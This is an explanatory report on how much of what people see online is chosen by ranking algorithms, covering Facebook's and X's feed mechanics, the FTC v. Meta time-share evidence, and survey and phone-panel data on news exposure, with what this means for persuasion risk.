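# How much of what people see is chosen by algorithms, and what that means for persuasion risk

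## What it means for an algorithm to choose what someone sees

Algorithmic selection means that software, rather than the user or an editor, chooses which of the available items appear on a person's screen, or in what order. Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, TikTok and search engines all work this way. Social media began without algorithmic selection. In the 2000s, neither Facebook nor Twitter (now X) let users reshare posts, and people received whatever the accounts they subscribed to posted, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Resharing then let posts spread from person to person, and Twitter relied almost entirely on that model until it introduced a ranked feed in 2016. TikTok, which launched the same year, made prediction the core of its product and gave the follower network a minor role.

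The shift to algorithmic ranking has raised the worry that whoever controls the ranking, or learns to game it, might change the opinions of very large numbers of people, and that more capable AI might make this easier. Judging this worry requires several measurements that public debate tends to confuse with one another, and understanding them requires knowing how a feed is put together.

### How a ranked feed is built

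A ranked feed is a stream of posts or videos whose order depends on a system's predictions of how the user will respond. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, explains how Facebook ranks posts. The system first gathers every post from the user's friends, the Pages they follow and the groups they have joined, leaving out posts flagged for breaking Facebook's rules. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500. Heavier models, which Meta says number over 100, then predict whether the user will comment on each post, share it, watch it to the end or scroll past. The system combines the predictions into one relevance score per post, sorts by score, and spaces out posts from the same Page or group so that they do not fill the screen. A separate system, described in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, recommends posts from strangers, drawing on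 public content that includes Pages and groups the user may not follow. Facebook inserts these recommendations among the scored posts and adds the advertisements last.

X has published more of its arithmetic. The company released the code behind its main feed, "For You", in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and X (2026) explains the process in the notes to a May update. One component fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows, while another searches the whole platform for posts that match the user's past behaviour. Filters drop duplicates, stale posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked accounts. A neural network then estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions, and the score is a weighted sum:

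score = Σ (weight of the action × probability that the user takes it)

Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. Suppose, with invented weights, that a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a block −50. A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and no chance of a block scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Another post with a 5% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a reply and a 0.2% chance of a block scores 0.05 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.25. The second post ranks higher, though the user is half as likely to like it and might block its author. X then lowers the scores of repeat posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, and shows the highest-scoring posts.

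The predictions rest mostly on how similar users responded to similar posts, and they are less accurate than the reputation of these systems suggests. On most platforms, a user engages with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5%, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay argues that the systems' power lies in the aggregate, in finding what will appeal to a great many people or to a particular niche. None of X's fifteen actions is a change of opinion. If such a feed shifts beliefs, it does so as a by-product of ranking for engagement, unless somebody deliberately sets the weights to steer them.

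A chronological feed doesn't use the predictions. It shows only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. It still isn't neutral, because accounts that post more often take up more of the feed.

Algorithms also rank search results, but the user's query limits what can appear. Meta's *Facebook Search AI system* collects only results relevant to the query before scoring them, whereas a feed has no query. A newspaper's front page is selective too, and probably reflects stronger opinions than either, but a human editor chooses it and every reader gets the same one. A critic can therefore see what all its readers see by buying a copy, whereas nobody can learn what a ranked feed shows the public by looking at their own.

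### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Suppose a user, Mara, opens an app and scrolls through 100 posts. A ranking system placed all 100. Fifty-five come from accounts she does not follow. Thirty of the 100 would also have appeared in the first 100 posts of a chronological feed.

Her *ranked share*, the fraction of her items selected by an algorithm, is 100%. Her *unconnected share* is 55%. The term comes from Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023), which uses "unconnected" for content from people, groups or accounts that the user does not follow. Connected content is everything from those they do follow. The *counterfactual difference*, the fraction of what she saw that she would not have seen without the algorithm, is 70%. It consists of the 55 posts from strangers, none of which would have appeared in a chronological feed, and 15 posts from accounts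 she follows that were too old to be among the newest 100. A chronological feed would instead have shown her 70 other posts from accounts she follows.

The *effect on her beliefs* is a fourth matter, and it can't be calculated from the other three. If the system swapped 70 recipes for 70 better ones, her politics didn't change, but they may have shifted a little if two of the 70 replacements were instead about an election she knew little about.

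The first three quantities can also differ from one another. NDTV's *Elon Musk Launches Following Feed On X* reported that X now uses its AI system, Grok, to rank even the "Following" tab by default. A user who stays in that tab can have a ranked share of 100% and an unconnected share of zero. Whether the counterfactual difference is also zero depends on how far they scroll, since someone who reads to the end sees the same posts in a different order. Most people stop well before the end, so the order determines which posts they see. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, a figure the Knight First Amendment Institute cites. Because the user chooses the accounts but the system chooses among their posts, Meta's phrase for connected posts, "content you've chosen to see", needs some care.

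Mara's 70% also depends on the assumption that she would have scrolled through 100 posts either way. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a field experiment on Facebook and Instagram, users moved to a chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content and more untrustworthy content. Without the algorithm, Mara would probably have spent part of that time elsewhere, and what she saw in her feed would not necessarily have been better.

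### What each instrument can measure

Platform records are the best source for the ranked and unconnected shares. A company logs every item and every second for every user, and only such logs can show, for instance, what share of time on Facebook goes to friends' posts or how much of TikTok use happens in its ranked feed. But the company chooses the definitions and what to release, and it usually releases data because a court or regulator forces it to. The logs also can't show what would have happened under a different algorithm unless the company runs an experiment, and they record clicks rather than opinions. As of 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay identified only two published studies in which a major platform examined the effects of its own algorithms.

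Surveys cover every platform at once, along with television and conversation. They are the usual way to measure beliefs, but they are much worse at finding out what influenced someone. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's feed of popular posts, rotating the same ten posts through different positions. Moving a post from the top to the lower half cut the odds that a participant would choose it by about 40%, yet participants rarely named position as a reason for their choices. People also judge persuasion poorly. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that how convincing a message seems to people rarely tracks how far it changes minds.

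A browsing panel is a group of people who let researchers record the pages they visit, so the researchers don't have to rely on people's memories. This works well for finding out which news sites people open and what page they came from. It works poorly for feeds, because a feed's address stays the same whatever appears in it, and because software on a computer misses what happens inside a phone app. Data donation, in which users request their activity records from a platform and give them to researchers, includes phone use and can cover years of history. However, the records contain only what the platform chooses to include, and a list of videos watched may omit the ones the user scrolled past. Both methods depend on volunteers, who may well differ from people who would refuse.

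An audit tests a platform from outside, often with automated accounts that follow a script and record what the platform shows them. Researchers can give two accounts identical histories except for one detail and see how the recommendations differ, which gives them more control than any study of real users. But scripted accounts are less realistic. A script that clicks on every partisan video shows what the system would recommend to such a viewer, but not whether many such viewers exist. Scripts also have no beliefs, so their use can't show whether the recommendations change anyone's mind.

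Field experiments can measure both the counterfactual difference and the effect on beliefs, because researchers assign real users to different versions of a service. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users of X to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. Some also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed, which allowed the researchers to make Mara's comparison with real users. Only 599 ran it at the end, all on desktop computers, so the evidence on content comes from a small and possibly unusual part of the sample. Even with more participants, such experiments would change only the current feed and leave in place the habits and followed accounts that years of ranking may have helped to form.

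Their results rely on *random assignment*, which means that chance alone decides who gets which version. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average in age, politics and even traits nobody measured, so a later difference larger than chance would produce must come from the version. Comparing people who prefer a chronological feed with people who do not would mix the effect of the feed with the reasons for preferring it.

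Some participants ignore their assignment. In the part of the X experiment where Gauthier and colleagues could observe the setting, 89% complied. Dropping the others would bias the comparison, since they probably differ from people who comply. An *intention-to-treat effect* therefore compares everyone by the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they complied. If 80% of people told to switch feeds do so, nobody in the other group does, and switching raises support for a policy by 10 percentage points among those who switch, the intention-to-treat effect is 8 points. It usually understates the feed's effect on people who use it.

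The *standard deviation* (SD) measures how widely people's answers are spread. Expressing effects in SDs allows comparison between different scales, such as a five-point question and a 100-point thermometer. On a bell curve, about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the average. An effect of 0.1 SD would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile, a change that is barely noticeable in one person but might be noticeable across an electorate. Researchers usually also report a *95% confidence interval*, which is roughly the range of effects compatible with the data. A result of "no effect" is much more informative when that range is narrow.

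### Receiving a message and accepting it

Political scientists have a standard account of the link between exposure and persuasion. Zaller's *Information, Values, and Opinion* (1991) built on earlier research that treated opinion change as two steps, in which a person receives a message and then accepts or rejects it. His book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) turned the idea into a general model. As quoted in Magazinnik's *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, the book counts a message as received when a person both encounters and understands it, and people who engage more with an issue receive more messages about it. They are also better at noticing when a message clashes with their existing leanings, and so at resisting it, which means the people who are easiest to reach are often the hardest to persuade.

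In its simplest form the model is a multiplication:

chance of persuasion = chance of receiving × chance of accepting once received

If one in a hundred people take in a message and it persuades one in ten of them, it persuades one in a thousand overall. Chen and colleagues point out that most research on the persuasiveness of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has measured only how well a message persuades the people who take it in. Participants in these experiments must read the message or hold the conversation. Outside the laboratory, people can scroll past, and campaigns spend heavily just to get voters' attention.

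Exposure data are relevant to the first factor. Exposure means only that an item appeared on the screen, whether or not the person noticed it, so it sets an upper limit on how many people can have received a message through that channel. A forecast of mass persuasion is wrong if it needs a larger audience than the channel has, however persuasive the messages are. Ranking can raise or lower the limit for a particular message, and might show political content to people who would never have looked for it. It can also change the balance between messages, which matters because people usually hear more than one side. Zaller's 1991 model includes two opposing flows of messages for that reason.

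Twenty years after the book, Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, defended the core model but thought the book had overemphasized the opinions people state in surveys. He cited evidence that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions but give those positions little weight when they vote. A shift in survey answers may therefore overstate political change, even in a well-run experiment.

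Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs or choices through communication, and manipulation is the kind of persuasion that bypasses or exploits the person's reasoning. A chatbot that gives a voter accurate evidence is persuading without manipulating, but it manipulates if it makes up a statistic or plays on the voter's loneliness to win agreement. Ranking is harder to classify. In the experiment by Chan and colleagues, position guided participants' attention, apparently without their realising it, which sounds like manipulation. But position had no significant effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made they found the posts, and newspaper editors have always used placement in much the same way.

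Most experiments on opinion cannot settle such cases, because they measure how much opinions changed but not how. A shift of 0.1 SD looks the same in the data whether honest reporting or a fabricated quotation caused it. Both are limited by their audience, since even a fabricated quotation can only deceive people who see it.

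## Time on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube: what company records show

Much of what the public knows about how Americans divide their time within these apps comes from an antitrust case. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, sued Facebook's owner, now called Meta. It argued that the company had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. Meta replied that people now use Facebook and Instagram mostly to watch strangers' videos, just as they use TikTok and YouTube, and that it therefore had plenty of competition. The time people spend on friends' posts became a central fact of the trial, and Meta produced internal records to establish it. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The U.S. District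 Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) contains these figures:

| App | Americans using it each month | Share of time on friends' content | Share of time on the main recommended feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 240 million | 17% | Reels: no figure, but the most-used part of the app |
| Instagram | about 225 million | 7% | Reels: more than half |
| TikTok | more than 170 million | about 1% in the Friends tab | For You: more than 70% |
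| YouTube | more than 200 million, including Canada | no figure | no figure |

The time shares for Facebook and Instagram describe January 2025 and come from Meta's records. Those for TikTok come from its executives' testimony.

Reels are short videos that Meta added to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021, copying TikTok. The judge found that they are "entirely unconnected". This is hard to take literally, because someone who follows a cook and watches her Reels is watching connected content by Meta's own definition, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that the company had put a Reels tab on users' profiles. Meta's exhibits probably sort time by part of the app rather than by video. If so, they somewhat overstate how much of what people watch comes from strangers. This hardly affects the share of time spent on ranked content, because software picks the Reels people scroll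 through, whoever made them.

Between early 2023 and January 2025, the share of Facebook time spent on friends' content fell by almost a quarter, which puts the earlier figure at about 22%. On Instagram it fell by more than a third, from roughly 11% to 7%. Over the same period, Reels' share of time more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram. On Instagram, only a small part of that growth came at the expense of friends' content, contrary to the usual account. If Reels now take more than half of Instagram time and their share has more than tripled, they gained at least 33 percentage points, while friends' content lost about four. Most of what Reels displaced must have been something else, presumably posts from celebrities, shops and other accounts that users followed without knowing the owner, along with older kinds of recommendation.

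### Why one exhibit gives 15% and another 25%

The shares of time cover the whole app. For Facebook's News Feed alone, the stream of posts that users see on opening the app, the court counted posts instead of minutes and found that fewer than 15% were original posts from friends. In the exhibit behind the 17% figure, friends' share of the News Feed is 25%. Judge Boasberg suggested that the higher number may include posts that friends reshare.

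If he is right, then of every 100 posts in the feed, about 15 are things friends made and about 10 are things friends passed on, such as a news article or a stranger's video. The 17% of time probably includes reshares too, since it comes from the same exhibit, in which case friends' own posts take up less than 17%. The count without reshares is better for judging whether Facebook still carries news of people's lives. The count with reshares may be more relevant to persuasion, because a friend who reshares a political article passes on an outsider's message and appears to endorse it personally.

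The share of time people spend on a type of content is also a poor guide to how many separate messages they see. In the *Federal Trade Commission's Post-Trial Findings of Fact* (2025), the agency calculated that people who use Facebook on a given day see an average of at least 57 pieces of friends' content, and that Instagram's daily users see at least 19. These numbers are compatible with Meta's percentages and rely on the classification of "friend" content that Meta's expert used. A photo takes a second or two to scroll past and a video takes much longer, so friends can supply many items while accounting for little of the time.

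### A lower and an upper bound for Facebook

If friends' content takes 17% of Facebook time, algorithms probably select more than the remaining 83%, because Facebook ranks friends' posts too and most of the 17% therefore belongs in the ranked share. The share that comes from strangers is probably less than 83%, since that figure includes posts from Pages that users follow and groups they have joined. It may also include things users went looking for, such as listings on Marketplace, Facebook's section for buying and selling. Advertisements may be included as well, and Meta's software selects those through an auction that favours ads the user is likely to find interesting.

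The published figures allow rough bounds on the ranked share. The upper bound is 100%, which assumes that Facebook's software chose or ordered everything people looked at. The true figure must be lower, because people also visit a friend's profile directly or open a link that someone sent them. The opinion gives no figures for time spent on these activities, so we can't estimate how much lower.

The lower bound uses the judge's finding that Americans spend a majority of their Facebook time watching videos. Subtracting all the time spent on friends' content leaves the least time that people can be spending on videos from anyone else:

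more than 50% (videos) − 17% (friends' content) = more than 33%

This result needs three assumptions:

- Both exhibits measure time in the same way and at about the same date.
- All friends' content is video. This is certainly false, since friends also post photos and text, but it keeps the estimate low.
- Every video from a non-friend reaches the viewer through the News Feed, Reels or another part of the app that ranks or recommends. This one errs in the other direction. If a tenth of that viewing began with a search, a link or a visit to a Page, the bound would drop to 30%.

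So the ranked share of Facebook time is between a third and 100%, and probably in the upper half of that range. The lower bound excludes everything friends post, as well as photos, articles and text from anyone else. If friends' videos also reach people mainly through ranked parts of the app, as Meta's description of its feed suggests, then all time spent on video counts as ranked and the lower bound rises to 50%. Counting News Feed posts without video would raise it further.

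At most 83% of time on Facebook is spent on *unconnected* content. There is no useful lower bound, because the opinion doesn't give the share of time spent on Reels or on followed Pages. On Instagram, Reels take up more than half of the time and friends' content takes up 7%. If we accept the finding that Reels are entirely unconnected, the unconnected share of Instagram time is between about 50% and 93%.

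### TikTok and YouTube

TikTok users spend more than 70% of their time in the app on For You, its ranked feed. The share of time spent on ranked content may be higher, because search results and other parts of the app may use ranking too. For You can also show videos from accounts the user follows, so the 70% figure doesn't measure time spent watching strangers.

TikTok's Friends tab illustrates why logs and surveys should not be mixed. The tab shows only posts from accounts that the user follows and that follow the user back, and people spend about 1% of their time on TikTok there. Yet in a survey that the court cited, 51% of respondents said they used TikTok to watch videos posted by their friends, about as many as said they used it for recommended videos. Both results may be accurate, because people can come across friends' videos in the For You feed, and they can open an app for something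 that takes up little of their time in it.

YouTube's best-known figure dates from January 2018, when Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, said that recommendations drove more than 70% of the time people spent watching. A YouTube executive testified at the Meta trial, but the opinion reports only that the service recommends videos based on each user's interests and what others are watching, and it gives no share of viewing time. The 2018 figure predates Shorts, YouTube's version of TikTok, which reached the United States in 2021. It also doesn't measure how many of the recommended videos came from channels the viewer already subscribed to, or whether the recommendations changed what people watched.

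People who spend less time on Facebook when its algorithm is turned off may just see another company's recommendations instead. The economist John List, an expert witness for Meta, recruited 6,000 people, tracked their phone use for four weeks, and then paid a randomly chosen group $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. They cut about two thirds of their time. Among those paid to use Facebook less, the web browser gained the most time. Among other apps, YouTube gained the most, followed by Instagram and then TikTok.

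### Who is choosing

The FTC and Meta disagreed about why friends' content had shrunk. The FTC argued that users kept saying in surveys that they wanted more from their friends, and that Meta could ignore them because they had no alternative. Judge Boasberg thought this theory made "no sense". He concluded that people simply post less than they used to and that, judging by their behaviour, they actually want Reels.

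The evidence on posting is fairly strong. On a given day, about 1 in 20 active Facebook users puts an original post in the News Feed, and about as many post an original story, a format that disappears after 24 hours. An internal Instagram presentation concluded that the ranking algorithm was unlikely to be the reason for friends' declining share and attributed the decline to "inventory decline." The FTC's figures are consistent with that explanation. By its count, the average American user has more than 450 Facebook friends. If all 450 were active and posted at the average rate, they would produce about 22 feed posts and 22 stories a day. Users already see at least 57 pieces of friends' content a day, a count that may include reshares. This crude comparison does not suggest that Facebook is hiding a large stock of friends' posts.

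Still, the supply of posts depends partly on what Meta does. The judge listed six causes of the change in the apps. One was a new social norm against posting publicly. He said the other five, which included better recommendation algorithms and the arrival of TikTok, had helped to create that norm. People may well share less with their friends when the feed is full of professional entertainment.

Meta's experiments are harder to interpret than the posting data. In one, Facebook showed some users 20% more content from friends and others 20% less. Time spent on Facebook was virtually unchanged in both groups. The judge treated this as evidence against the claim that users want more friend posts, but it is equally evidence that they don't want fewer. If friends supplied 15% of posts at the start, the experiment compared feeds with about 12% and 18%. Within that range, users' behaviour gave Meta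 no reason to prefer either mix, so the company was free to choose. The experiment is little evidence of how people would respond to a feed in which friends supplied half the posts.

The effect was much larger in the Reels experiment, in which Meta gave Reels to most Instagram users and withheld it from a control group. People with Reels spent 48% more time on Instagram, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. Mosseri testified that he could think of nothing else that had "ever moved time by 48 percent". A similar experiment on Facebook had similar results. Instagram users with Reels spent less time on the main feed and slightly less on Stories, so some of the Reels viewing replaced time in the places where friends' posts appear.

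This makes it hard to argue that Meta forced Reels on an unwilling public. Judge Boasberg added that Reels carried fewer ads and were costing Meta money in the short term, which made it implausible that the company was pushing them on people who disliked them. But he also noted that Meta was losing young users to TikTok and built Reels to keep them. Meta therefore had good reason to promote the format before it was profitable.

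The larger problem is that the experiments measure time spent. This is a good measure of what people want if they spend their time as they would choose to on reflection. But people who say they want to see more from their friends and then watch strangers' videos for an hour may be wrong about what they want, or may be giving in to something they would rather resist. Neither the experiments nor surveys can distinguish these cases.

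The FTC had a better argument in the testimony of its expert Clifford Lampe, who called the effect of default experiences on how people use apps "incredibly powerful". The FTC cited this to support its claim that Facebook is still mainly for friends, since the app opens on the News Feed and Stories. The same reasoning implies that whoever sets the default has considerable control over what people see. Lampe's testimony did little to help the agency at trial, partly because he conceded that he had not considered how people spend their time on the apps.

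Both sides are partly right, because users and software make different choices. A user decides to open Instagram and keep watching. Meta decides where Reels appear and how many to mix into the feed, and its system picks each video from millions of candidates. The Reels experiment provides good evidence about the user's decision, but almost none about whether people would have picked those particular videos or minded getting different ones. For persuasion, a change in which videos people see matters most.

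### Meta's interest in the numbers, and the appeal

Meta had a strong interest in a low figure for friends' content, because a smaller share makes its apps more like TikTok and YouTube and weakens the case that it is a monopoly. In its appeal brief, Meta put friends' posts at "less than 15% of posts in Facebook's news feed and 5% on Instagram's feed", as quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). For Facebook, it used the lower of two figures, not the 25% from its other exhibit.

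This is a reason to check the definitions, though probably not to reject the numbers. The FTC had years to gather evidence and could cross-examine Meta's witnesses, and the FTC's own count of friends' content used Meta's classification. Meta's executives were also discussing the shift to Reels in emails from 2022, well before the trial. The definitions are still a weakness, especially on Instagram, where people follow accounts instead of adding friends. Somebody had to decide which of those accounts belong to friends, and the opinion does not include the rule they used.

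The FTC gave notice of appeal in January 2026. In its opening brief, it argued that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued, not when the case came to trial (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, 2026). The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which supports reversal, objected that the court had given decisive weight to Meta's experiments on how people divert their time between apps, including List's. Meta asked the appeals court in August to uphold the ruling (MLex, *Meta urges US appeals court to affirm win in FTC's monopolization case*, 2026). A week later, the court had still not scheduled oral argument, according to a brief the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed in support of Meta. The FTC was still pressing its appeal in early October (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

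The FTC could win without discrediting the time figures. The trend they describe even helps its argument about timing, because when the agency sued in December 2020, Instagram's Reels were only months old and Facebook had none.

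## News: how much of it arrives through platforms

The time people spend in ranked feeds, which is more than half of all time on Instagram, is a poor guide to where they get their political information, because someone can watch Reels for an hour without seeing anything about politics. The best-known figures on this come from an annual survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. Its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) covers about 97,500 people in 48 countries and territories. Of these, 54% got news from social media and video networks, 52% from television and 51% from news organisations' own websites and apps.

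Social media and video networks ranked first among news sources for the first time, mostly because use of the alternatives fell. Since 2020, use of television for news has fallen by 13 percentage points and use of news sites and apps by 12, while use of the networks has been largely stable. But people now rely on the networks more. Thirty percent call them their main source of news, up from 22% five years ago, and 12% use no other source, twice the share in 2020.

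### Why 54% is not a share of attention

These figures measure *reach*, the fraction of people who used a source at all. The three largest add up to 157%, so many respondents must have used more than one. Someone who watches a half-hour bulletin every evening and notices one headline on Facebook counts once for television and once for social media, although they got three and a half hours of news from television that week and a few seconds from Facebook. Such cases may be common, because on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, most users say they generally see news only when they are there for other reasons.

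The question about main sources comes closer to measuring attention, but it produces only a ranking. A person who gets 40% of their news from social media, 35% from television and 25% from websites would call social media their main source. Reliance can also be far lower than reach. For example, 46% of respondents get some news from online creators, but only 3% depend entirely on creators who focus on news.

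The 54% figure is not the share of people who get news through algorithmic selection. It leaves out Google Discover, a personalised feed of articles on phones, which the survey treats as a news aggregator. It also includes people who read posts from newspapers they chose to follow, where software only affected which posts appeared near the top.

Chatbots have a much smaller reach. The Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that 1% call them their main source. The institute found no growth in the United States or in the United Kingdom, where the figure was 4%, the lowest anywhere. But in August 2026, 15% of American adults said they got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026). Use may have grown after the Reuters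 Institute's survey, which took place early in the year, or Pew's looser wording may include people who ask a chatbot about the news only once a month. Only 1% of Americans prefer chatbots as a source of news, compared with 28% for television and 19% for social media. Neither survey's chatbot figure is meant to cover the AI summaries in search results.

All these answers depend on memory and on what each person thinks of as news. Amy Ross Arguedas, who co-wrote the Reuters Institute's report, warned that people may not remember what they did and may give the answer that sounds better. These errors have no simple correction because they go in both directions. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) summarises research comparing people's answers with their activity logs, which found that Facebook users overestimated the time they spent on the site but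 underestimated how often they visited it.

### Measured news use, from television to the phone

*Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen, Howland and colleagues, 2020) is the classic attempt to measure people's whole media diet. Its data are now old, but its method is still instructive. It combined panels run by the audience-measurement companies Nielsen and Comscore, which recorded what Americans watched on television and did on computers and phones from 2016 to 2018. The average adult spent 460 minutes a day on media, and at most 14.2% of that was news. Adults spent 54 minutes a day on television news and 9.7 minutes on online news, so television accounted for about 85% of news time. Even people aged 18 to 24 spent more time on television news than on online news, at nine minutes a day compared with five.

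The definition of news included breakfast shows, celebrity news, late-night comedy and all time spent on portals such as Yahoo, so the political share of media time was presumably well below 14%.

The estimate for social media is the weakest part of the study, because the panels could not record what appeared in people's feeds. Allen and colleagues instead looked at the links people followed out of each platform. If 4% of the links followed from Facebook had led to news articles, they would have counted 4% of Facebook time as exposure to news. They acknowledged that this method missed political posts without links, a gap that has become more serious as feeds have filled with video that people watch without leaving the app.

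Television has changed even more. In June 2024 the same research group launched an online dashboard that extends the charts with newer Nielsen data (Reissman 2024, *Mapping how people get their political news*). CSSLab's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, which is mostly about television despite its title, gives some of the results. Americans under 45 have cut their television viewing, not counting streaming, by 75% since 2016. About 83 million people have almost entirely stopped watching television news. People aged 55 and over still watch 50 minutes of national news a day, while those aged 18 to 24 watch three minutes. The 54-minute average already combined people with very different habits in 2018, and it now describes hardly anyone under 45.

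*Digital News Consumption* (Aridor, Dekel and colleagues, 2026) measured what people see on their phones much more directly, using data from a screen-time app on Americans' Android phones during the 2024 presidential campaign. With the users' permission, software checked the screen every three seconds for more than 500 words and names connected with the election, such as "ballot" and "Kamala Harris". It worked in every app, including private messages, and covered an average of 1,170 people a day, according to Kellogg Insight's *Political News?* (2025).

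The median person had one of these terms on screen for about 21 seconds a day, or 0.1% of five and a half hours of phone use. They came across about 13 terms a day, just over half as many as in an average *New York Times* article about politics. When Aridor and colleagues asked 223 researchers and experienced forecasters to guess the median exposure, the typical answer was 45 minutes.

News apps accounted for 0.74% of the average person's exposure, or between 0.9% and 4.9% if estimated visits to news websites are included. Social media, music and video apps together supplied 47%, messaging and search supplied 19%, and browsers and all other apps supplied the remaining third. This is the best available evidence that political information now reaches people mainly through platforms, at least on phones, but it also shows that people see little political information.

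The method probably did not miss most of the politics. It works well on text: at least one keyword appears in about 98% of election articles in the *New York Times* and Fox News, and in 87% or 88% of random 250-word extracts, which are roughly what fits on a screen. It is less reliable on video, because the software picks up spoken words only where there are captions or a transcript. But the panel saw the names of the 100 most visible celebrities almost ten times as much as those of the 100 most visible politicians, and a general failure to detect names would have affected both groups.

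*Most political content on smartphones appears in brief, fleeting bursts* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a smaller study that found more political content. Muise and colleagues collected nearly five million screenshots from 115 Americans over two weeks and classified slightly under 2% as political, or about five minutes of the 4.6 hours a day that phones were active. A few heavy users raise this average considerably. One participant saw more than an hour of political content a day, while many saw only seconds. The two studies' results differ less than the headline figures suggest, because one is a median for election terms and the other is an overall share for politics in general.

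The inequality is large in every such panel. In the 2024 data, people at the 10th percentile had about two seconds of exposure a day, and people at the 90th had 114 seconds. *Days, Schedules, and Attention* tracked the browsing of 384 young Swiss people, and 51 of them accounted for half of all the time spent on news.

### Politics in the feed

Feeds contain a larger share of politics than these phone measurements suggest. Greenfield, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What's Political on TikTok?*, asked 366 people to mark which videos from their own TikTok feeds they considered political. On average, they marked 16.85%. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected posts from the public Facebook pages and groups that about 1,100 Americans followed and classified 18% as political.

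The Facebook figure covers what those pages and groups published between 2012 and 2023, but Facebook's ranking chose which of those posts people saw. Followed pages and groups also supplied only 30% to 40% of what people saw in their feeds in 2021 and 2022. Zaman and colleagues call their result consistent with the 14% from the older study of all media. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because their figure is the political share of posts and the 14% is the share of time spent on news.

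The TikTok figure is harder to reconcile with 21 seconds a day. If someone watches TikTok for half an hour and gives every video equal time, 16.85% of that time is about five minutes, or 14 times the median exposure on the entire phone. The participants defined politics broadly enough to include gender and sexuality rights, and people who volunteer to label political videos may see more of them than most. But Aridor and colleagues' conclusion held when they added political issues to their keywords, so the definition cannot fully explain the gap. Many political videos probably contain no keyword that the software could read, and viewers may swipe past others within a second or two. The 21 seconds is therefore best treated as a low estimate.

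Platforms influence these shares. In 2024, when Meta had stopped recommending political posts, the same people saw less election content on Facebook than on other apps, and more on X. Elon Musk's name was 20 times more likely to appear on X, which he owns, than on Facebook. X users reported seeing more of him than they wanted, so the system probably wasn't just giving them what they liked. Meta reversed its policy in early 2025, so its apps may well show more politics now than they did in the panel.

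Even so, differences between people accounted for 78% of the explained variation in exposure, and differences between apps for 22%. Guy Aridor concluded that people see little political news "because they apparently don't want to." That conclusion is too strong, because the analysis can't separate a person's preferences from an algorithm's response to them. If a feed learns that one user skips politics and another lingers on it, and shows them different things, the analysis counts that as a difference between people. It also explains only about a quarter of the total variation. It is still good evidence that no single platform policy determines how much politics people see.

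### What people are shown and what they click

Politics looks even rarer in browsing panels, which miss whatever people see in a feed without clicking. *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* found that news made up just 0.8% of website visits in its American panel and 2.7% in Spain, the highest share among the countries studied. A study of a personalised news app gives a partial answer to whether clicks are a fair sample of what people see.

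In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) analysed the app's records from January to June 2026. For 698 users, the records showed both the topics they said they were interested in and the articles they opened. The category they clicked most was among their stated interests in 77% of cases, only 15 percentage points more than the 62% found when the lists of interests were randomly swapped between users.

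Clicks were also more concentrated than recommendations. In the raw data, the largest category made up 37% of recommended articles and 69% of clicks. Much of this gap is a statistical artifact, because the app recommends far more articles than anyone opens, and a person who clicks only once has all their clicks in one category. Park therefore compared each user's clicks with random samples of the same number of recommendations, and included only the 251 users with enough activity. The gap then shrank to about seven percentage points.

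The study also used a concentration index, calculated by squaring each category's share and adding the results. A reader who divides their clicks equally between two topics scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and one who divides them 70 to 30 scores 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The average gap between the scores for clicks and recommendations was 0.082, about the same as the gap between those two readers.

These results don't establish that the algorithm offers variety and people refuse it. Only 11% of the clicks that could be checked were on articles in the user's recommendation list for that day, when chance alone would have produced 9%. About two thirds of clicks came from the app's headline sections. If a few big stories dominated those sections, clicks would be concentrated whatever readers preferred. The records also don't show whether users scrolled far enough to see the articles on their lists.

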